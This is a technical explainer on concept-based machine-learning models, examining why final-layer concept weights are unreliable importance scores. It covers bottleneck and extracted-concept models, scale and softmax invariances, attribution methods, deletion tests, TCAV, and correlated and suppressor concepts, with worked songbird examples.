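# Reliability of Weights as Importance Scores in Concept-Based Models

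## What are concept-based models, and what are their weights used for?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from properties with ordinary names, called concepts, such as "red wing" in a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" in an x-ray of a knee. Most such models work in two stages. A neural network turns the input into one number per concept, and a much simpler final stage turns those numbers into a prediction. Concept-based models are an attempt to make predictions easier to explain. The intermediate numbers in an ordinary network have no names, so a doctor who wants to know why it graded a knee as severe learns little from inspecting them.

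The final stage of a concept-based model is usually a weighted sum of concept values. Many papers use weight-based attribution, which ranks concepts by the size of their weights and treats that ranking as a ranking of importance. For example, if "red wing" has the largest weight for a species, they report it as the most important concept for that species. The ranking is sometimes right, but how much a concept matters also depends on the values its weight multiplies.

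For one class, the final linear layer computes

logit = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ + b

Here c₁ is a concept score, the number the model assigns to the first concept for a given input. The concept weight w₁ links that concept to the class and, like the constant b, stays the same for every input. The logit is the model's raw output for the class, before a standard function converts the logits of all the classes into probabilities. The product w₁c₁ is the concept's contribution, the amount it adds to the logit for that input. Suppose "red wing" has a weight of 2 and scores 0.9 on one photograph and 0 on another. Its contribution is 1.8 on the first photograph and 0 on the second.

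A concept's contribution depends on the baseline, the reference value against which we measure its effect. Multiplying weight by score uses a baseline of zero, while using the dataset mean makes the contribution w(c − c̄), and both are correct. For the bird without red wings, the first method gives a contribution of zero. If the weight is 2 and the average "red wing" score is 0.3, the second gives −0.6.

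Importance can also be local (for one prediction) or global (for a whole class or dataset). Contributions are local, but averaging or counting them over many inputs gives a global measure. A weight doesn't change from one input to the next, so it can't be local.

### Bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is meant to make its prediction from the concept scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard version, reviving an idea from 2009 work on recognising faces and animals. The method needs training data labelled with both the concepts and the outcome to be predicted. One of the paper's datasets, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), contains 11,788 photographs, each labelled with one of 200 species and with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A network g learns to predict the attributes from the image x, a function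 f learns to predict the species from the attributes, and the whole model is f(g(x)).

Koh and colleagues tried three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true attribute labels but uses g's predictions at test time. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's outputs. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the species error plus λ times the concept error, so a small λ allows the concept scores to shift towards whatever improves species prediction. On CUB they chose λ = 0.01, and the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test birds, compared with about 24% for the other two and 17.5% for an ordinary network. The same freedom makes leakage more likely, meaning that concept scores carry class information beyond what the named concepts express. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and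 Zhang, 2025) puts leakage first among the problems of supervised concept models.

The training order also changes the inputs that the weights multiply. In the independent bird model, f is trained on zeros and ones, while in the other two it is trained on unbounded raw scores, so a weight of 2 doesn't mean the same thing in all three. Some bottleneck models have no concept weights to read. To grade knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for f, so no single coefficient links "bone spur" to severity.

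Labelling every training image with 112 attributes is expensive. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid this by using an already trained network without changing it. For each concept, they collect some images that show it and some that don't (50 pairs in their experiments), which can come from a different dataset. They run these images through the network to get their embeddings, the vectors of numbers it produces internally, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept's vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Where no example images exist, they take the vector from the text encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps pictures and phrases into one shared space. An image's concept score is the projection of its embedding onto the concept vector. They then train the final linear layer with a penalty that pushes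 many weights to zero.

With only eight concepts, this model came close to the original network at telling malignant from benign skin lesions (0.947 against 0.963, where 1 is perfect ranking). It did much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, where its accuracy was 52.0% against the original network's 70.1%. For such cases, Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid that keeps the concept layer fixed and adds a second linear predictor that works directly on the embeddings. This raised accuracy to 68.0%. The concept weights in the hybrid are unchanged, but part of each logit now comes from a term with no named concepts, and a ranking of the weights doesn't show how large that part is.

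Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the human labels altogether. Their procedure runs in this order:

1. Ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for the features, surroundings and broader categories of each class. Then delete phrases that are too long, too close to a class name, near-duplicates of one another, or absent from the training images.
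2. Compute the existing network's features for every training image, and use CLIP to score how well each image matches each phrase.
3. Train a linear projection of the features so that each output rises and falls with the CLIP scores for its phrase, and drop any concept whose output still matches poorly.
4. Freeze everything so far and train a sparse final linear layer, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

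On ImageNet, a benchmark with over a million training images, the resulting bottleneck model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the original network. No person checked individual images for "a red head" or "a high elevation", so each concept score reflects only what the projection learned from CLIP.

### Concepts extracted from a trained network

The other family starts without a list of concepts. Researchers take a finished network, look for recurring directions in its internal activations, and work out afterwards what those directions stand for. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods all solve versions of one problem. Feed n images of a class through the network and record the p activations of some layer for each image. That gives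 a table A with n rows and p columns. Then look for two smaller tables such that

A ≈ UVᵀ

The k columns of V are the extracted concepts, each a direction in activation space. Each row of U, written u, holds the k concept scores of one image. The methods differ in the constraints they add. K-means clustering assigns each image exactly one concept, while principal component analysis requires the directions to be orthogonal. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in U or V. Sparse autoencoders compute U with a neural network and limit the number of nonzero scores.

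Suppose the layer is the last one before the output. The network's own logit for a class is then aW + b, where a is the row of activations and W holds the class's trained weights. Substitute uVᵀ for a:

logit ≈ uVᵀW + b

So VᵀW, a list of k numbers, serves as the concept weights. These effective weights are computed from the extracted directions and an existing layer, rather than trained directly. Earlier layers generally have no such list, because the computation from them to the output is not linear.

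The effective weights describe the reconstructed activations exactly, but how well they describe the real ones depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. In Fel and colleagues' tests on the last layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, non-negative factorisation left a relative reconstruction error of 0.57, where 0 would be perfect.

A good reconstruction doesn't show which concepts matter to the decision either. In Fel and colleagues' example of a St Bernard on a lawn, "grass" may be needed to reproduce the network's activations but matter little to the decision "St Bernard". Importance therefore has to be calculated separately, and the weight is the candidate score that takes the least computation.

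### How a weight becomes an importance score

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that one can explain what information a bottleneck model uses by looking at the weights of its final stage, and their sample explanations are lists of concept weights. For example, their skin-lesion model relies on "blue whitish veils" and "irregular streaks" for malignant lesions and on "regular streaks" for benign ones.

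In *Explain via Any Concept*, Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) train an image classifier whose features align with CLIP's, so that any phrase a user types has a vector in the same space. For each class, they find the mixture of phrase vectors that best reproduces the classifier's trained parameters, and they call the fitted coefficients α importance scores. In the logit formula, α multiplies the similarity between image and phrase, so it acts as a concept weight. How well the mixture reproduces the classifier depends on the phrases. The rebuilt classifier identified 44.1% of birds correctly when it used 5% of a large machine-generated concept list, and 82.94% when it used 20%. The fit produces equally authoritative-looking coefficients in both cases.

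When Tan and colleagues explain a single photograph, of a yellow-breasted chat, they switch to judging which concepts matter by the concept score, which is raw similarity with no weight involved. The scores in that example run from about 12 to 34, and "blue iris" and "color of a deep ocean" both get around 13 even though the bird is yellow. This model evidently doesn't give absent concepts a score of zero, so zero is an odd baseline for it.

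The most explicit definition is also a recent one. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, build an image model whose last feature layer outputs only zeros and ones, treat each output as a concept, and ask a language model to guess its meaning from the classes that switch it on and off. They define a concept's importance for a class as |w|, the absolute value of its weight, and state that a higher score means a more significant contribution to the classification. For the bird Bewick's Wren they list the top five:

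| Concept, as named by the language model | Importance score, \|w\| | Value on correctly classified wrens |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological niche | 0.1069 | 1 |
| Bill shape | 0.0941 | 1 |
| Habitat | 0.0922 | 0 |
| Foraging mechanics | 0.0879 | 0 |
| Plumage pigment | 0.0840 | 1 |

On a correctly classified wren, the third and fourth most important concepts are off, so they add zero to the logit. Their high ranking may still be right. If both weights are negative, these concepts lower the wren logit when they are present, so their absence helps identify a wren. But the scores are absolute values and omit the sign, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell evidence for the class from evidence against it.

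Park and colleagues also explain one misclassified wren, for which bill shape and pigment are off and habitat and foraging are on. If the weights' signs follow the typical pattern, positive for the three concepts that are usually on and negative for the other two, the five concepts add 0.285 to the logit for a typical wren and −0.073 for the misclassified one. This is a reasonable explanation of the error, but it comes from the contributions, since the importance scores are identical for both birds.

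Some authors do report contributions. Oikarinen and colleagues draw the final-layer weights when they want a global picture of a class: "citrus fruit" connects strongly to both "Orange" and "Lemon", while yellow colours connect to "Lemon". For single decisions they switch to weight times score, after rescaling every concept to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data, which makes the dataset mean the baseline. One of their charts shows "a red head" as the largest contribution for a red-headed woodpecker, and the lack of "a rosy breast" also raises the logit. (Readers should watch the label "NOT" in these figures. In the weight diagrams it marks a negative weight, and in the single-decision charts it marks a below-average score.)

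Fel and colleagues also prefer a contribution-type score, which at the last layer equals u times the effective weight when the baseline is zero. They measure a concept's global importance by counting how often it has the highest local importance across the images of a class. For lemons, peel texture ranked first in 90% of the images.

### Three questions that look alike

The importance of a concept can mean at least three things, and a table of weights rarely indicates which one applies.

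A concept's importance can mean how much the model's output changes when we change the concept's score and leave everything else in the model alone. In a linear final layer, the weight is exactly the change in output per unit of score, and the contribution is the change in output when the score moves from the baseline to its present value. We can calculate both without any facts about the model's subject matter, such as birds or knees.

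A concept's importance can also mean how much knowing the concept tells us about the class. This is a question about the data, and one could answer it from the labels without training a model. The answer may differ a good deal from the weight, for instance when two concepts carry the same information and the model uses only one of them. It also depends on how people prepared the labels. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy bird attributes by majority vote. If more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. As a result, each attribute is more closely tied to the species in the labels than in the photographs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that their skin-lesion weights agree with medical knowledge. This is reassuring, but it compares the model's weights with what is known about lesions, and a model could have sensible-looking weights while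 most of its logit came from somewhere else.

The question can also be about the world, asking what would happen to the class if the concept itself changed. Koh and colleagues set this question aside and illustrate it with knee swelling. Suppose swelling accompanies severe osteoarthritis but doesn't cause it. A bottleneck model can still make good use of a swelling score, and correcting a wrong score can improve the predicted grade. But inducing swelling in a patient wouldn't give her osteoarthritis, and by the same reasoning reducing it wouldn't cure her, however large the weight on swelling is.

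## What does a weight measure?

A concept weight is the change in the logit per unit of concept score. Working out how much a concept contributes to the logit therefore requires its score as well as its weight.

People judge a feature's importance in a linear model in two ways, which can rank the same concepts in opposite orders. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, states that a linear model's parameters serve as the feature attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, say that practitioners who debug linear models look at each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value.

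Suppose a model uses three concepts to decide whether a photograph shows a certain songbird, and take the constant b to be zero.

| | 1. Yellow belly | 2. Feathers | 3. Webbed feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 2.0 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Score c on this photograph | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Dataset mean c̄ | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Contribution from zero, wc | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Contribution from the mean, w(c − c̄) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

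The webbed feet concept has the largest absolute weight, although this bird doesn't have webbed feet. Feathers contribute the most, 1.5 of the logit's 2.3, when measured from a baseline of zero. But the average feathers score is 2.8, so feathers hardly distinguish this photograph from the average one. The logit would be 1.54 if every score were at its mean. This photograph's logit is 0.76 higher, and yellow belly accounts for 0.6 of that difference.

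*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example with money. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone with new money to invest should look at the coefficients, which favour the second investment by about ten to one. But suppose the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Then $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, which doesn't fit its total.) Ancona and colleagues call the coefficients "local" attributions because they describe small changes around an input, and call the products of coefficient and investment "global". Usually, "local" instead means "for one prediction".

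Comparing coefficients works in this example because both investments are in dollars. Concept scores have no such common unit.

### The scale of a concept score

Take any concept and divide its score by ten on every input, then multiply its weight by ten. The product is the same as before:

(10w)(c/10) = wc

Every logit and prediction therefore stays the same. In the songbird model, the feathers score becomes 0.3 and its weight becomes 5.0, now the largest absolute weight of the three. Any positive number works in place of ten, so one can put any concept with a nonzero weight at the top of the ranking.

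In practice, the scale of a concept score comes from the training procedure. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that scores in standard bottleneck models depend mainly on magnitude, rather than on how well the image aligns with the concept. For extracted concepts, the scale can be arbitrary. In a non-negative factorisation A ≈ UVᵀ, multiplying one column of V by ten and dividing the matching column of U by ten leaves the approximation unchanged but makes the effective weight ten times as large. Unless the software fixes the length of each concept vector, comparing these weights is meaningless.

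Adding a constant to the scores causes a different problem. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) constructs two networks with identical weights and predictions. One network's inputs equal the other's plus a fixed amount, and the constant term cancels the difference. Similarly, if we add 1 to every webbed-feet score in the songbird model and raise b from 0 to 3, the weights and predictions stay the same. But the contribution of webbed feet, measured from a baseline of zero, changes from 0 to −3.0, which is now the largest contribution in absolute size. Measured from the mean, the contribution is still 0.06, because the mean also rises by 1.

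Adding a constant to a concept's scores leaves its weight unchanged, but rescaling the scores changes the weight. The concept's contribution measured from zero is unaffected by rescaling but changes if a constant is added. Its contribution measured from the mean stays the same in both cases. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists invariance to both changes among the axioms for attribution methods and illustrates it with temperature. If a developer converts a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius, the attributions should stay the same for the same physical input and baseline.

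Researchers usually standardise weights to account for the scale of the concept scores. They multiply each weight w by the standard deviation σ of its concept score over a dataset. The standardised weight wσ is the change in the logit when the score rises by one standard deviation. Dividing the scores by ten makes the weight ten times larger and σ ten times smaller, so wσ stays the same. The size of a standardised weight, |w|σ, is also the root mean square of w(c − c̄) over the dataset, where c is the concept score and c̄ is its mean. It therefore measures the concept's typical contribution relative to the mean.

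Suppose the standard deviations in the songbird dataset are 0.25, 0.4 and 0.14. The standardised weights are then 0.5, 0.2 and −0.42, so yellow belly moves to first place by absolute value, with webbed feet close behind. Webbed feet would have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14 if the concept scored 1 on 2% of photographs and 0 on the rest. In that case, webbed feet change the logit by either −2.94 or +0.06 relative to the average. The 0.42 is the root mean square of these changes across all photographs, and no single photograph has a contribution of that size.

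Standardised weights also depend on the dataset. If we calculate σ from songbirds only, the webbed-feet concept never varies, so its standardised weight falls to zero, although the model hasn't changed.

Some published weights are already standardised. For example, Oikarinen and colleagues train the final layer on rescaled concept scores. Park and colleagues use binary concepts, which have the same unit but can differ in spread. A concept that is on for half the images has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for one that is on for 1%. If the two concepts have equal weights, their typical contributions differ by a factor of five.

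### What softmax leaves undetermined

Most classifiers convert logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each class's logit by the sum over all classes:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. Adding the same number δ to a concept's weight for every class raises every logit by δc on an input where the concept has score c. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(δc), which cancels, so no probability changes. The predictions therefore determine only how a concept's weights differ between classes, not their absolute level.

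Suppose the songbird model has a second songbird class, with weights 0.5, 0.4 and −3.0 and again no constant. On the photograph above, the second species has a logit of 1.4 and the first has 2.3, so the first species gets a probability of 0.71. Adding 3 to both webbed-feet weights makes them zero but leaves the probability at 0.71. The change wouldn't affect the probability for a bird with webbed feet either. In this two-class model, webbed feet has the largest absolute weight but no effect on any prediction.

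Contributions to a single logit have the same weakness. Feathers add 1.5 to the first species' logit, but they also add 1.2 to the second's, so they account for only 0.3 of the 0.9 gap. Yellow belly accounts for the other 0.6. A concept's contribution to the model's choice of one species over another is its score times the difference between its weights for the two species.

Adding a third class can make webbed feet matter again. Suppose the model also recognises a duck, with a webbed-feet weight of 2. The concept now separates the duck from both songbirds, whose weights are 5 lower. The predictions determine only this gap, so the three weights could equally be 0, 0 and 5.

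The sign of a weight is no more reliable than its size. If the webbed-feet weight were −3 for one songbird and −4 for the other, webbed feet would count in favour of the first in a choice between the two. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes both problems for class activation maps, heatmaps that combine a network's internal feature maps using its final-layer weights. Adding the same constant to a feature's weight for every class inflates that feature in the heatmap without changing the probabilities. Many such maps also discard negative values, which can remove a feature that favours the class relative to its rivals.

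*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to all the logits can change their gradients in any way while leaving the training loss the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering an image network so that every logit depends heavily on the units at one corner of the last pooling layer. The class probabilities stay the same, and so does a heatmap computed from them to locate a soccer ball, but the heatmap computed from the logits changes radically. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that even without tampering, two training runs could produce models with the same outputs and very different logit gradients.

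One remedy is to subtract from each weight the average of that concept's weights over all classes, which gives the same result for every equivalent version of the model. Training often does something similar. Among equivalent versions, a penalty on the sum of squared weights is smallest when each concept's weights have an average of zero, and a penalty on the sum of absolute weights is smallest when their median is zero. In a sparse layer trained with the absolute penalty, a nonzero weight can therefore be read as a departure from the typical class. A layer trained without a penalty lacks this reference point, so it needs the subtraction. None of this applies to a model with a single output, such as a severity grade for a knee.

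### Attribution methods in a linear layer

Researchers developed many attribution methods for image pixels and nonlinear networks. Fel and colleagues apply these methods to concept scores and work out what each one computes in the last layer. The table below lists their results, with u for the concept score and w for the effective weight. For integrated gradients, it uses the standard definition, which gives a result that differs from theirs by a factor of two.

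| Method | What it calculates for a concept | Result | Songbird example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the logit as the score changes | w | 2.0, 0.5, −3.0 |
| SmoothGrad | Average slope over noisy copies of the scores | w | 2.0, 0.5, −3.0 |
| VarGrad | Variance of the slope over noisy copies | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | Slope times score | wu | 0.8, 1.5, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Change in score from the baseline, times the average slope along the way | wu | 0.8, 1.5, 0 |
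| Occlusion | Fall in the logit when the score goes to zero | wu | 0.8, 1.5, 0 |
| RISE | Average logit over random masks that leave the concept intact | b + ½(total + wu) | 1.55, 1.9, 1.15 |

Most of the results in the table follow from a straight line having the same slope everywhere. Averaging the slope over noisy copies of the input or along a path returns the weight, and its variance is zero. Methods that multiply the slope by the concept's score return the contribution instead of the weight.

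RISE multiplies every concept score by a random number between 0 and 1, then averages the logit over the cases where the concept being measured keeps its full score. The other concepts keep half their contribution on average. The result is b + wu + ½(total − wu), where "total" is the sum of all contributions, which simplifies to the expression in the table. RISE therefore ranks concepts by contribution, but its values aren't the contributions themselves. For example, webbed feet add nothing to the logit but get a value of 1.15.

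Fel and colleagues' appendix gives ½wu for integrated gradients. The half appears to be a slip. For a baseline u₀, the method computes

(u − u₀) × ∫₀¹ (slope of the logit at u₀ + α(u − u₀)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In a linear layer the slope is w at every point, so with a zero baseline the result is wu. The appendix instead differentiates through α, which puts an extra α inside the integral, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is ½. This conflicts with the completeness property proved by Sundararajan and colleagues, that the attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. In the songbird example they should add up to 2.3, and the halved values add up to 1.15. It also conflicts with a result of Ancona and colleagues, who had already shown that gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion all coincide on a linear model. Halving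 every score leaves the ranking intact, so the error doesn't affect what Fel and colleagues go on to prove.

### Deletion, insertion and μFidelity

Fel and colleagues compare importance scores using three tests of faithfulness borrowed from work on pixels. Two of them, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE* (2018), which also introduced the masking method. *RISE* objects to checking heatmaps against boxes drawn by people because a network may rely on something other than what people would mark. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes deletion as removing pixels in decreasing order of importance and measuring the area under the curve of the class probability. A good result is a fast drop in probability, which gives a small area. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels, and a large area is good.

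C-Deletion, the concept version, sets concept scores to zero one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the output after each removal. C-Insertion starts with all scores at zero and restores them. (Fel and colleagues' main text says this happens in increasing order of importance, but their proof restores the most important first, as the test requires.) For the songbird photograph, C-Deletion gives these results:

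| Order of removal | Logit after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|
| By contribution: feathers, belly, feet | 2.3, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.65 |
| By signed weight: belly, feathers, feet | 2.3, 1.5, 0, 0 | 0.88 |
| By absolute weight: feet, belly, feathers | 2.3, 2.3, 1.5, 0 | 1.65 |

Fel and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that, for any linear layer, no order of removing concepts lowers the logit faster than removing those with the largest contributions first. Removing a concept lowers the logit by its contribution, regardless of which concepts have already been removed, so the logit after n removals is lowest when the n concepts with the largest contributions are gone. Sorting by contribution achieves this for every n. The paper's proof uses matroids, structures on which repeatedly taking the best remaining item gives the best overall set. Any score that sorts concepts in the same order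 is equally good, which covers gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE.

C-Insertion adds no independent evidence here. Restoring a set of concepts adds exactly as much to the logit as removing them would subtract, so when b is zero, the two areas always sum to the full logit. For the contribution order, the areas are 0.65 and 1.65, which sum to 2.3.

C-μFidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order. Choose a number m, draw random sets S of m concepts, and for each set record the fall in the output when those concepts go to zero. The metric is the correlation ρ between these falls and the summed importance scores φ:

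μF = ρ( Σᵢ∈S φᵢ , g(u) − g(u with the scores in S set to 0) )

where g(u) is the output for the concept scores u. The idea comes from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), which leaves the baseline open and mentions the training mean as one option. A recent restatement in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that both quantities must vary, since otherwise the correlation is undefined. VarGrad fails this condition in a linear layer because it gives every concept zero.

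In a linear layer, the fall in the output is the sum of the removed contributions, so contributions reach the maximum correlation of 1 (Theorem 3.2). Multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change the correlation. Neither does adding a constant to every score, because all the sets are the same size and their totals change by the same amount. RISE would lose its perfect correlation if the sets varied in size. For the songbird photograph with m = 1, the correlation with the falls in the logit is 0.71 for the signed weights and −0.99 for the absolute weights.

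These theorems are close to being true by definition. The tests count a concept as important if setting it to zero lowers the logit, and a contribution is the amount by which setting it to zero lowers the logit. Changing any of three assumptions can change the winner:

- **Removal means setting the score to zero.** If removal meant setting the score to its dataset mean, the best scores would be the contributions from the mean, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.06. The contributions from zero would reach a correlation of only 0.10.
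- **The output is one logit.** The original deletion test used the class probability. In the model with two songbirds, removing yellow belly lowers the probability from 0.71 to 0.57, while removing feathers lowers it to 0.65. Yellow belly should therefore go first, although feathers contribute more to the logit.
- **The layer is linear.** In earlier layers, the effect of removing one concept can depend on which others are present. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study can match the output change for every set of removed features only if the model behaves linearly. In their experiments, this nearly happened with a shallow network that classified film reviews. Fel and colleagues find that their eight methods generally become more faithful towards the end of ResNet50, but their guarantee covers only the last layer.

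The theorems also use signed contributions, so "important" in these tests means "raises this logit". A webbed-feet concept with a score of 1 would lower the songbird logit by 3.0, more than any other concept in the photograph changes it, but the optimal deletion order would remove it last. Sorting by absolute contribution instead ranks concepts by the strength of their influence in either direction.

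### TCAV at the last layer

Kim and colleagues' *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the first importance score designed for concepts. The method gets a concept vector v from a linear classifier, as in a post-hoc bottleneck model. Conceptual sensitivity for an input is the slope of the class logit when the activations move in the direction of v. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs on which this slope is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras would mean that moving towards "stripes" raises the zebra logit on 90% of zebra images. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar add that a concept counts as related to the class only if its score differs significantly from the scores of random concepts.

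In the last layer, the TCAV score can only be 1 or 0, as Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV*. The logit is W·a + b, where a is the vector of activations and W the class's weights. Its slope in the concept's direction v is W·v, which doesn't depend on a. The slope is therefore positive for every input, which gives a score of 1, or for none, which gives 0. For an extracted concept, W·v is the effective weight, so TCAV keeps only its sign. Yellow belly and feathers would both score 1, and webbed feet would score 0.

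A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because negative and zero sensitivities both produce it (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026, *α-TCAV*). When the true sensitivity is near zero, small errors in the estimated concept vector can flip the score between 0 and 1. More examples make the vector more accurate, but if the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the sign still depends on the remaining error. Practitioners often train several concept vectors and average their scores. A last-layer average of 0.6 would then mean that 60% of the vectors had a positive slope, and it wouldn't describe any difference between images.

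Schnoor and colleagues replace TCAV's yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets the steepness. With α = 1 and the songbird weights as sensitivities, the scores are 0.98, 0.69 and 0.001. These scores reflect the size of the sensitivity, which TCAV discards. But in the last layer the score is only a rescaled version of the weight, so it depends on the length of the concept vector just as the weight does.

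The restriction to 0 and 1 applies to the logit. The slope of class k's probability is pₖ times the difference between that class's sensitivity and the probability-weighted average sensitivity of all classes. This average varies from input to input, so with three or more classes the slope's sign can vary too.

TCAV and the concept weight can also lead to different conclusions about whether a concept matters at all. Yeh and colleagues describe a method that, like Tan and colleagues', expresses a class's weight vector as a mixture of concept vectors and uses the coefficients as concept weights. Suppose the class's weight vector equals the vector for "yellow belly", which has a dot product of 0.6 with the unit-length vector for "yellow wing". The mixture then contains only "yellow belly", so "yellow wing" gets a weight of zero. Its TCAV score is still 1, because moving the activations towards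 "yellow wing" also moves them towards "yellow belly". The concept weight measures a concept's effect with the other concept scores held fixed, while TCAV lets them change.

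## What do weights show when concepts are correlated?

If two concepts nearly always appear together, the training data contain few examples in which one concept's score changes while the other's stays fixed, so very different weights can give the same predictions. Correlation can also produce a large weight for a concept that has nothing to do with the class.

### Duplicate concepts

Suppose a bird model has the concepts "yellow belly" and "yellow underparts", and both have the same score c on every photograph. Together they add w₁c + w₂c = (w₁ + w₂)c to the logit, so only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. If the best sum is 2, the data can't distinguish between these three models:

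| Weights (belly, underparts) | Ridge penalty, w₁² + w₂² | Lasso penalty, \|w₁\| + \|w₂\| | Amount added to the logit if the scores were 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (10, −8) | 164 | 18 | 10 |

Underparts look irrelevant in the first model, as important as the belly in the second, and like strong evidence against the species in the third.

If developers penalise large weights during training, the choice of penalty decides the ranking. A ridge penalty is smallest when the two weights are equal. A lasso penalty excludes (10, −8) but is the same for (2, 0), (1, 1) and every other split without a negative weight. (Both penalties also pull the sum a little below 2, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

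A small difference in scale is enough to determine which of two otherwise identical concepts the lasso keeps. If the underparts scores were 10% larger on every photograph, a weight of 1.82 on underparts alone would have the same effect as a weight of 2 on the belly, so the lasso would drop the belly. Ridge would keep both, with weights of 1.00 on underparts and 0.90 on the belly. A zero in a sparse final layer can therefore mean either that a concept is irrelevant or that it nearly duplicates a concept with a slightly larger scale.

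Contributions have the same problem. On a photograph where both scores are 0.5, the contributions are 1 and 0 in the first model, 0.5 and 0.5 in the second, and 5 and −4 in the third. They add up to 1 every time, so the contribution of the pair is well defined even though the split isn't. Reporting near-duplicates as a group is the simplest remedy. (Whitening, which trains the concept scores to be uncorrelated, is a more ambitious one.)

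Each of the three sets of weights still correctly describes its own model. The last column of the table shows that the models' predictions would differ if somebody edited one score and left the other alone. This difference doesn't appear on any photograph in the data.

Real concepts are rarely exact duplicates, but strong correlation has nearly the same effect. Suppose two concept scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Replacing the weights (1, 1) with (2, 0) changes the logit by the difference between the two scores, which has a standard deviation of 0.32. The logit itself has a standard deviation of almost 2, so the two models fit the data almost equally well. Replacing (1, 1) with (10, −8) changes the logit by nine times as much, and that model would fit the data noticeably worse. In ordinary linear regression with two concepts, a correlation of r multiplies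 the standard error of each weight by 1/√(1 − r²), which is 3.2 here. This is one reason weights can change when developers retrain a model.

### Suppressor concepts

Yellow bellies and yellow underparts are both informative about the species. A suppressor concept does not help predict the class by itself, but the model gives it a nonzero weight because it cancels noise in another concept.

One example is a model that separates a red bird species from a brown one, with equal numbers of photographs of each. The redness score averages +1 for the red species and −1 for the brown one, but warm evening light also raises it. A separate lighting score, which measures how warm the light is, averages 0 for both species, so it can't separate them by itself. Within each species, redness and lighting have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r.

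Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights for this situation when the noise is Gaussian. The weights that make the fewest errors are proportional to the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix times the difference between the class means. The means differ only in redness, so only the first column of the inverse matters, and it is proportional to

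(1, −r·s₁/s₂)

The second number corrects for lighting. For every unit of warmth in the lighting score, the redness score is on average r·s₁/s₂ higher than it should be for the bird's colour, and the model subtracts that amount.

With r = 0.8 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the model computes redness − 0.8 × lighting, apart from an overall scale. A brown bird at sunset might have a redness of 1 and a lighting score of 1.5, which gives −0.2, so the model correctly classifies it as brown. A red bird in the shade might have a redness of −0.2 and a lighting score of −1, which gives 0.6, so the model correctly classifies it as red. Redness alone would get both wrong. Over all photographs, redness alone is right 84% of the time and lighting alone 50%, but the combination is right 95% of the time because subtracting the lighting term cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6.

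The species has no connection with the light, but someone who reads these weights as importance scores will conclude that lighting matters almost as much as redness and that cool light is evidence for the red species.

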